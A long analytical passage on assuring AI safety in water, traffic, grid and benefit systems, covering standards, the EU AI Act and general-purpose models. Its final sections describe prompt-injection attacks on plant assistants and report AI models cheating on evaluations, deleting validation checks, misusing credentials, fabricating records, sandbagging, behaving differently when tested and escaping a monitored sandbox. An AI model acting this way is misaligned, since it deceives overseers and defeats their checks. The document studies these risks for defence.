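A learned component is harder to show to be safe because its developers usually cannot write down the correct output for every input. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except possibly in the simplest applications. Adelard says engineers can still justify using AI in a plant by showing that any failure of the AI would be harmless,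 that other equipment or staff would prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

The main international guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose text is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Class I is AI that existing safety standards can handle, such as a simple linear formula with numbers set by hand. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared.

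It also sorts AI by its role. Usage level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system, and level D covers AI that is kept separate and cannot affect the safety function. A traffic optimiser behind a sound controller and monitor would probably count as level D. If its odd requests made the monitor act more often, it would fit better in level C, which covers AI with an indirect effect on safety. Only level D allows a system to keep learning while in use.

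TR 5469 describes several protective designs. One is a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's output inside a safe range. The range has to be wide enough for the AI to do more than follow the limits, but narrow enough to exclude dangerous outputs.

A fixed output limit is also not enough when the danger builds up over time. Suppose a pump fills a 500-cubic-metre tank at 100 cubic metres an hour and its valve takes six minutes to close. Even a permitted flow will eventually overflow the tank, and up to 10 cubic metres can enter while the valve closes. The safety layer must therefore start closing the valve by the time the tank holds 490 cubic metres, whatever flow the AI commands.

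Another design switches to a simpler controller when a monitor detects trouble. At a waterworks, the simpler controller could set the dose in proportion to flow, and operators would then adjust it by hand. The monitor can check whether incoming data resemble the training data, but upper and lower limits on each reading may miss new combinations. For example, a model might have been trained on cold water and on cloudy water but never on water that was both, and such water would still pass each limit.

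Even a perfect safety cage does not show that the AI is useful. Adelard points out that a random number generator could also meet a requirement to stay within safe limits. A plant owner still needs evidence, such as that from Haining's parallel lines, that the model outperforms a conventional controller.

### Building a case for a dosing model

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case alongside the model. Haining's coagulant model can illustrate its six stages, although the model's developers did not use AMLAS.

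Engineers start from a hazard at the plant, such as badly settled water reaching the filters. They turn it into a requirement that a model can meet, for instance that the dose it sets should never be more than 10 per cent below the jar-test result when the river's turbidity is between 5 and 400 NTU. The next stage is to specify and collect the data, which should include storms in every season. Developers then train the model, and testers verify it on separate data. Finally, engineers install it and test the whole system in realistic conditions.

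Such a process would probably have highlighted Haining's shortage of storm data. It might not have prevented the failures, since the model failed again after retraining on storms. AMLAS also requires engineers to log the wrong outputs they expect and to design the plant to stay safe despite them. At Haining, this would mean an automatic alarm and a tested way to return to manual dosing. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a similar handover for a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. The car monitors the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

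AMLAS allows shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in its real setting while a stable one stays in control. Liu's six weeks of passive running were a test of this kind, but they came before the summer storms, so a safety case based on them should not have covered storm conditions.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Producing that much evidence is a heavy burden for a small utility with one IT worker. The utility could buy a product that already has a safety case, but it would still have to check that its own river and sensors matched the assumptions in that case.

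AMLAS mainly covers models trained in advance on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards for its actions. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists AMLAS among the guidance applicants may consider.

When a model is retrained, its safety case has to be reviewed again. Programmers who fix conventional software can often show which functions the change affects and retest those. Adelard warns that retraining can change a model's behaviour in apparently unrelated ways, so more of the testing has to be repeated. A waterworks that retrains its model every month may therefore never test one version through a full storm season. It could reduce the amount of retesting by keeping the output limits and the backup controller unchanged.

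A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft of worked examples, closed in April 2026. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) proposes extensions to conventional methods that may narrow the remaining gaps. New requirements will make safety cases easier to compare, but storm data that is missing now will still be missing.

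### Substitutes in public administration

A conflict monitor can detect a dangerous output without traffic data, because it is always wrong to give crossing traffic green lights at the same time. A false debt of $5,200, however, looks the same as a true one, so no physical device can block it, and a program can identify it only with reliable information about the person's income. Public bodies therefore have to rely on procedures, which vary in how much they prevent.

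An impact assessment is similar to a hazard list. In it, officials describe whom a system could harm and how, preferably before they buy it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the standard ISO/IEC 42005 offers a method for assessing how one AI system affects people and society. An organisation cannot be certified under 42005. It can be certified under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers how it manages AI in general, so it is weak evidence that a particular benefit score is safe.

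An assessment also prevents harm only if somebody has to act on it. Australian officials had a legal warning about income averaging before Robodebt began, but the scheme still went ahead. An assessment would be more like a safety layer if an independent body could block the system from starting until the agency had dealt with each serious hazard.

A pilot on a random sample provides stronger evidence, and the 3/p rule applies to it too. If an agency fully checks 300 randomly chosen debts and finds none wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 notices a week, that could still mean almost 200 wrong ones each week.

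Detecting a large failure takes far fewer cases. Michigan's review of MiDAS's computer-only cases suggested that 85 per cent of the findings were wrong. At that rate, the chance that ten randomly chosen findings would all be right is 0.15¹⁰, or about six in a billion, so carefully checking ten cases would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

Machine time is an obstacle in testing flight control software, but here the computer can process test cases quickly, and finding the right answer for each case takes longer. Investigators may need payslips from an employer or an interview with the claimant, and they should reach their own conclusion before seeing the computer's. The sample must also include people who do not reply, because Robodebt averaged their incomes by default.

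Notice and appeal let the affected person correct an error, but they depend on that person's time, records and confidence. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 letters, each claiming a false debt. If 90 per cent arrive, 60 per cent of the recipients challenge the debt and 90 per cent of the challenges succeed, the process corrects 486 debts and leaves 514 uncorrected. A safety device that failed this often would not meet even SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten.

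The steps may also fail together. Somebody with irregular work is more likely to get a false debt from averaging, and may have moved house or lost old payslips. Appeals are more useful if they can stop the whole system. For example, an agency could suspend new decisions whenever more than a tenth of a month's appeals succeed, until staff have checked a random sample. This rule would have stopped MiDAS early, because few of its fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

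Suspending a debt while somebody disputes it is probably the closest equivalent to a traffic signal flashing red. The agency collects more slowly, but a mistake does less damage. For a genuine debt of $2,000, a six-month delay at 5 per cent interest costs the agency $50. Some debtors will dispute a correct debt to gain time, and some may spend the money before the agency can collect it. These losses seem small compared with taking money from someone who owes nothing, as Michigan did to Grant Bauserman.

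Suspending collection only after a dispute does not help people who never saw the letter. A stronger safeguard would block collection until the agency had evidence for the exact period of the debt. Software could enforce this with a simple rule, such as requiring a fortnightly pay record for every debt, and testers could check the rule separately from whatever system selected the case. This would have stopped the cleaner's false debt under Robodebt, but it would not have protected Dutch parents punished for a late document, because the records in such a case could be accurate.

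## Which systems the law covers

Engineers often write safety cases because a customer or an industry standard requires one. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is making some of that work a legal duty. The Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Most AI systems fall into neither group and face few or no duties.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains the duties that come with high-risk status. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, document its design and declare that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and tell those affected that AI is being used.

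### Is old software an AI system?

These duties apply only if the software is an "AI system". The Act's definition depends mainly on whether the software "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The software does not have to keep learning once it is in use. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count machine learning as AI, along with expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. They exclude fixed rules, classical trial-and-error methods, long-established optimisation and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. The table applies the guidelines to the kinds of system described so far, as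 if all were used in the EU.

| System | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signal plan | No | Fixed rules |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably not | Arithmetic under fixed rules |
| Hand-written fuzzy controller | Unclear | Encodes expert knowledge, but people wrote every rule |
| SCOOT | Unclear | Searches for better timings, but by a long-established method |
| PSA court score | Disputed | Logistic regression |
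| Neural network that predicts chemical doses | Yes | Learned from data |
| Rotterdam's fraud score | Yes | Learned from data |

SCOOT is hard to classify because the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet excludes a chess program that searches ahead without learning from data. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and SCOOT has been in use since 1980.

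The dispute over regression probably matters most. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that lenders often use regression to assess credit risk, so the exclusion could have a large effect. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression used to decide who gets a benefit is still an AI system. It adds that a system's age should be irrelevant.

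ICCL's reading seems better, because the guidelines distinguish between making a system compute faster and adjusting how it decides. Under the other reading, an agency could avoid the Act by replacing Rotterdam's 500 decision trees with a regression that treated people in much the same way. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Neither reading would bring Robodebt's averaging under the Act.

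### What counts as a safety component

The Act lists most of its high-risk uses in Annex III. For infrastructure, the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified the term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts energy-saving factory software, whose failure may only waste power, with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down.

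According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also set the condition that the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law on resilience. The same signal controller could therefore be high-risk in a city whose road authority is designated but not in a town whose authority is not, even though a fault could kill someone in either place.

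The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes | No | Traffic systems can work without it |
| Senses pressure in the drinking-water supply | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
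| Forecasts energy demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | No direct link to harm |

By these examples, Google's Green Light would probably not be high-risk because it only suggests signal timings to engineers, but a controller like San Anselmo's would be high-risk because it changes the lights itself.

The reason for excluding demand forecasts could also apply to traffic lights, because the controller and the conflict monitor at a junction, not SCOOT, handle the core safety functions. The Commission's best reply is another of its examples, in which a faulty traffic control system causes gridlock and delays ambulances, which a conflict monitor cannot prevent. But a bad electricity forecast can also cause harm that other equipment does not fully prevent.

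Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 10,000 megawatts and keeps 500 in reserve. The reserve covers the error if demand reaches 10,300, but at 10,700 the operator is 200 megawatts short and may have to cut off some customers. Excluding the forecasting software from the law is reasonable if the operator sets the reserve independently and makes it large enough for the worst plausible error. The exclusion is much harder to defend if the same software also sets the reserve. The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast "can affect grid stability".

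The draft is also inconsistent about warning systems. It classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. It also excludes a system that warns the control room of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. The draft should also consider the risk of missed warnings, as happened in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently.

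The rule on dangerous failures could cover some systems that are otherwise excluded. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, for consumer products, the draft treats an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, a model that sets chlorine doses would presumably qualify, even if the waterworks bought it to save chemicals. The case is less clear for a model that sets coagulant doses if the plant also has a fixed dose limit and an independent alarm.

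These examples may still change. The European Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the amended definition became law, and took comments until 23 July. In September, its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page still described it as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

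### Dates and systems already in use

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on social scoring and several other practices |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses, including infrastructure, benefits and credit |
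| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that suppliers could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards.

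An Annex III system that is already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Suppose a firm sells its first AI signal controller in March 2027. A private toll-road company could buy the same model in 2032, and neither company would have high-risk duties. A city could also use it, but the city and the supplier would have to comply by 2 August 2030. If the first sale were delayed until January 2028, the duties would apply from the start.

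This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make the system safer. The limit on changes is also unclear. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Older systems never had such an assessment, so a waterworks that retrains its dosing model every month cannot easily tell whether it still has the exemption.

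### Scoring people

The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public bodies, and old systems are not exempt. It covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

A housing office would probably break the ban if it used AI to score applicants partly on their library fines and then refused them flats. A bank normally would not break it by refusing someone a loan because of missed loan payments. The ban covers only AI systems, so it might not apply to a scheme in which clerks add up points under written rules, as in some Chinese cities.

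Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also covers credit scoring, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

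Whether the annex covers a score that only selects benefit claimants for investigation is less certain. The better argument is probably that it does, because the investigation is meant to establish whether to reduce or reclaim a benefit, and the score is part of that process. An agency could argue that such a score does not determine eligibility.

### Two rulings on automated decisions

Other laws apply whether or not the software counts as AI, as the SyRI judgment showed for human rights law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. The right could apply to a debt notice like Robodebt's.

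In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making any decision and the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

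The ruling weakens a common defence of benefit scores, which is that a human makes the final decision. If caseworkers nearly always follow the score, the agency may have to treat the score as the decision. Selection would still need to have a significant effect on the claimant. A home visit or a delayed payment might qualify, but a request for one document probably would not.

The second case, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the details are a trade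 secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Such an explanation is easy to give for a points-based score. The defendant with 4 points on the PSA could be told that, without last year's missed hearing, they would have had 2 points and a final score of 3 instead of 4. An agency could also change one fact and rerun Rotterdam's 500-tree model, but the effect of that fact might depend on many others.

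### The United States and the United Kingdom

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the cities and utilities that run most traffic signals and waterworks. CISA and its Australian counterpart have published principles for AI in industrial equipment, but following them is voluntary.

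Britain relies mainly on existing regulators and general law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on automated decisions in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations can now make most decisions with significant effects on people by computer alone if they inform those people and let them contest the result and obtain human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings, because the Court of Justice made them after the United Kingdom left the EU. The government's transparency standard for algorithmic tools is policy rather than law.

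## What changes with a general-purpose model

A waterworks could choose its coagulant dose with a numerical model like Haining's, which calculates the dose from a few sensor readings. Or it could give a large language model the same readings, the operators' log, the plant manual and the weather forecast, and ask what dose to use. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) distinguish general-purpose systems from narrow AI by their ability to adapt to context, reason across different kinds of information and use external tools. These abilities weaken most of the steps engineers use to show that a dosing controller is safe.

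| | Numerical dosing model | Language model in the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A few readings, each with a known range | Any text, including logs, manuals and emails |
| Outputs | One number | Any text, plus actions if it can use tools |
| Specification | Written for this task | Developer never specified this task |
| Repeatability | Same readings give the same dose | Same question can give different answers |
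| Test coverage | Most of the input range | A small sample of possible texts |
| Updates | When the plant retrains it | Often when the vendor chooses |
| Manipulation | False readings | False readings and hidden instructions |
| Explanation | A formula, or very little for a neural network | Fluent, but possibly untrue |
| Fallback | Dosing by flow or by hand | The same, but one vendor's outage could affect many plants |

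### Testing, repetition and updates

Engineers can test the numerical model across its working range. If it takes five readings and they try 100 values of each, there are 10 billion combinations. At a microsecond per combination, a computer could calculate all the doses in under three hours. The test would find almost any dose above a limit and almost any sudden jump in dose between neighbouring readings. The engineers would then know what doses the model can produce, though not whether those doses suit the water.

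No such test is possible for free text. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word notes in the operators' log. Most would be nonsense, but nobody can list the ones that make sense. Tools add to the problem, because a model that can choose among ten actions at each step has a trillion possible paths through a 12-step task.

The specification also has to cover more kinds of action. A requirement that the dose never fall more than 10 per cent below the jar-test result could apply to either system. But a language model with access to the plant's computers might also edit the log, email a supplier or change an alarm setting, none of which the numerical model can do. Engineers have to decide which of these actions to rule out.

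Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each candidate i a score zᵢ, and the software usually picks one at random with probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only likely doses are 20 and 30 milligrams per litre, and 20 scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model would recommend 30 about 12 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 2 per cent. Engineers can make the answers nearly repeatable by setting the temperature close to zero. The model will then keep giving its highest-scoring answer even if it is wrong, and rewording the question may change the scores.

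If a model's answers to the same input vary, testers have to repeat each test. By the 3/p rule, they need about 300 runs without a mistake to show that the model gets a given situation wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. For 200 situations, that is 60,000 answers. A program can mark them if each answer is a number, but marking free-text advice takes much longer.

A vendor's update can make a model's test results obsolete. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of an Anthropic model on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. When told that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 53 per cent of runs, down from 57, while Fable 5.2 took it in 7 per cent, down from 34. A test that the model could easily recognise would therefore have been roughly accurate for the old version but would have understated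 how often the new one takes the shortcut. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

A waterworks could avoid unplanned updates by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. It would then have to decide when to install a safer version, and repeat its tests each time.

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's data sheet might contain a line in white letters on a white page telling the model to recommend a dose of 60 milligrams per litre. A numerical model would never read the sheet. False sensor readings can mislead it, but the plant can compare those numbers with a second sensor.

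Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack of this kind on an electricity grid. The attacker tampers with a document source that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Other software may then reuse the false information, which makes recovery harder.

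Models differ widely in how well they resist such attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tried 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a 94.3 per cent chance of compromise for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even the lower risk adds up if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

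### The cyber agencies' guidance

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance on AI in operational technology with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way to divide an industrial site into levels, from the sensors and valves at the bottom to the office network at the top.

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI |
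|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and pumps | None, but they supply data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect local anomalies |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Predictive models that warn of faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents |

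The levels describe common and possible uses and do not set rules. But the guidance does say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be too unreliable and can make up plausible but false information.

Models have improved since then, so reliability alone may become a weaker objection. The lowest safety integrity level allows one dangerous failure in ten demands, and about 30 trials without a failure would be enough to show that a model meets this standard. It would be harder to choose 30 trials that represent the emergencies a plant will face. The result would also have to hold after the vendor updates the model and when an attacker has written some of the text the model reads. The agencies' conclusion therefore still seems right for safety decisions, though it does not rule out using a language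 model to search manuals or draft maintenance plans.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check first whether established technology already meets the need. If they use AI, the plant should preferably send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and they should set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional or manual control. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity so investigators can tell them from an employee's.

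The agencies also want limits on AI that controls equipment without human involvement. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose matching oversight to the task. They accept full automation where people are too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, if the design ensures safety. For high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service, they would require a person's approval first. Coagulant doses change over minutes or hours, so a waterworks usually has time for such approval, though it adds little protection if the operator accepts every suggestion.

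### Chatbots that nobody approved

The guidance assumes that a plant's managers decide where to use AI, but staff often decide for themselves. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 reported that staff used chatbots without approval. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early on. One interviewee estimated use at close to 80 or 90 per cent of people.

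Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and writing code. But staff had also uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. At one organisation, data-leak detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents remain useful to attackers for years, so an upload can help an intruder long afterwards.

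Interviewees knew of no unapproved AI agents and no use of AI in safety-critical work. Managers' reports of widespread use are credible because admitting it does them no credit, but they may not know about use that staff hide. If an operator asks a chatbot on their phone for a chlorine dose and types the answer into the control panel, the record looks like any other manual change. Nobody will have tested the chatbot for that purpose, and investigators may never learn that the operator used it.

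Staff used unapproved chatbots mostly to work faster, and approved tools arrived late because some organisations plan their spending four or five years ahead. Vendors also switched on AI features in approved software before anyone had assessed them. Several interviewees thought that strict blocking would push staff onto personal devices, which the employer cannot monitor. Many organisations provided an approved chatbot and monitored the use of others, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it. For a utility, a written rule against taking plant settings from a chatbot would probably be easier to enforce than a general ban, provided that plant operators must record the source of each manual change.

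### What developers test

A safety case covers one application in one setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot write one for every job customers may give it. Developers and government institutes instead run capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can do things such as break into a computer network. They also use adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems try to make the model misbehave.

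Adversarial testing is useful for comparing models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, says that testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next. They still found some way around the rules of every system they tested. For a waterworks, these results show that newer models are harder to misuse, but not how often a model recommends a bad dose.

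Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a long document released with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for two Anthropic models. The card covers subjects including biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and prompt injection. Most of these dangers could arise in many kinds of use. A plant owner can use system cards to rule out unsuitable models, but then has to test the remaining candidates on the plant's own water.

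Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Meeting these duties does not certify the model for water treatment, and a utility that turns a general-purpose system into a safety component can itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of that role.

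OpenAI wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", according to a statement quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misconduct. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

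Capability scores can mislead too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model, and found that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. AISI considers its cheating rates minimum estimates because its monitor may have missed some cases. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it came from shortcuts that would be useless at a plant.

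### Models that suspect a test

A conflict monitor reacts to voltages on a test bench exactly as it would at a junction, so engineers can assume that one that passes will work the same way on the street. Developers of general-purpose models can no longer rely on that assumption. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

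A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would in real use, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the results are wrong. But only about 40 of every 1,000 runs would be free of such suspicion, which leaves very few for comparison. If the model behaved well in all 40, the 3/n rule would show only that its rate of misconduct was below about 7.5 per cent. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways.

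The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether the models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae.

A wrong guess about the purpose of the test seems to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the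 wrong one substantially lowered it.

This result is better for safety than the reverse, but a test that underestimates good behaviour is still a poor measure. The tests also only roughly matched real cases. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports the opposite worry from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that a model might deliberately underperform in a test, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces.

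Anthropic's reviewers judged that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts they scored. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The owner of a water treatment plant would need that estimate to decide how far to trust the tests.

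Narrow software can also detect tests. Volkswagen's diesel engine software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But engineers had to write that behaviour into the code, where an inspector with access could find it. A general-purpose model can develop the same ability without anyone intending it.

Monitoring the model as it works, the obvious alternative, is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated isolated computer while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest simulation, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier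 models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The developer had switched off its safeguards, and the experiment measured ability, not how often a model would try this unprompted. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### Unusual cases and explanations

General-purpose models have an advantage in unusual situations. If an operator notes in the log that a landslide has muddied a tributary, or a supplier reports that the latest batch of coagulant is 10 per cent weaker, a language model can take this into account. Haining's model had no input for either fact, and it failed in storms that its records covered poorly. But a language model with this information may still choose the wrong dose. A trial on parallel treatment lines, like Haining's, would show whether the extra information improves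 the result.

A waterworks could get some of this benefit without giving the language model control. The numerical model would set the dose, and the language model would read the notes and warn operators about conditions the numerical model cannot detect. Operators would lose a few minutes checking a false warning. If the language model missed a problem, the plant would be no worse off than before, as long as the operators kept checking for themselves.

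A language model can also explain its advice in ordinary words, whereas a narrow neural network gives only a number. This helps if the explanation names facts that an operator can check, such as a rise in turbidity since noon. The explanation is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. When AISI asked the models in its cybersecurity tests whether they had cheated, the models identified their misconduct and called it wrong less than half the time. peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes said its solutions used different numbers from those in its code. CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial plants.

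Robodebt and MiDAS were simple systems and were still unsafe. A simple system can be easy to test, but this protects people only if someone tests it and has the power to stop it.

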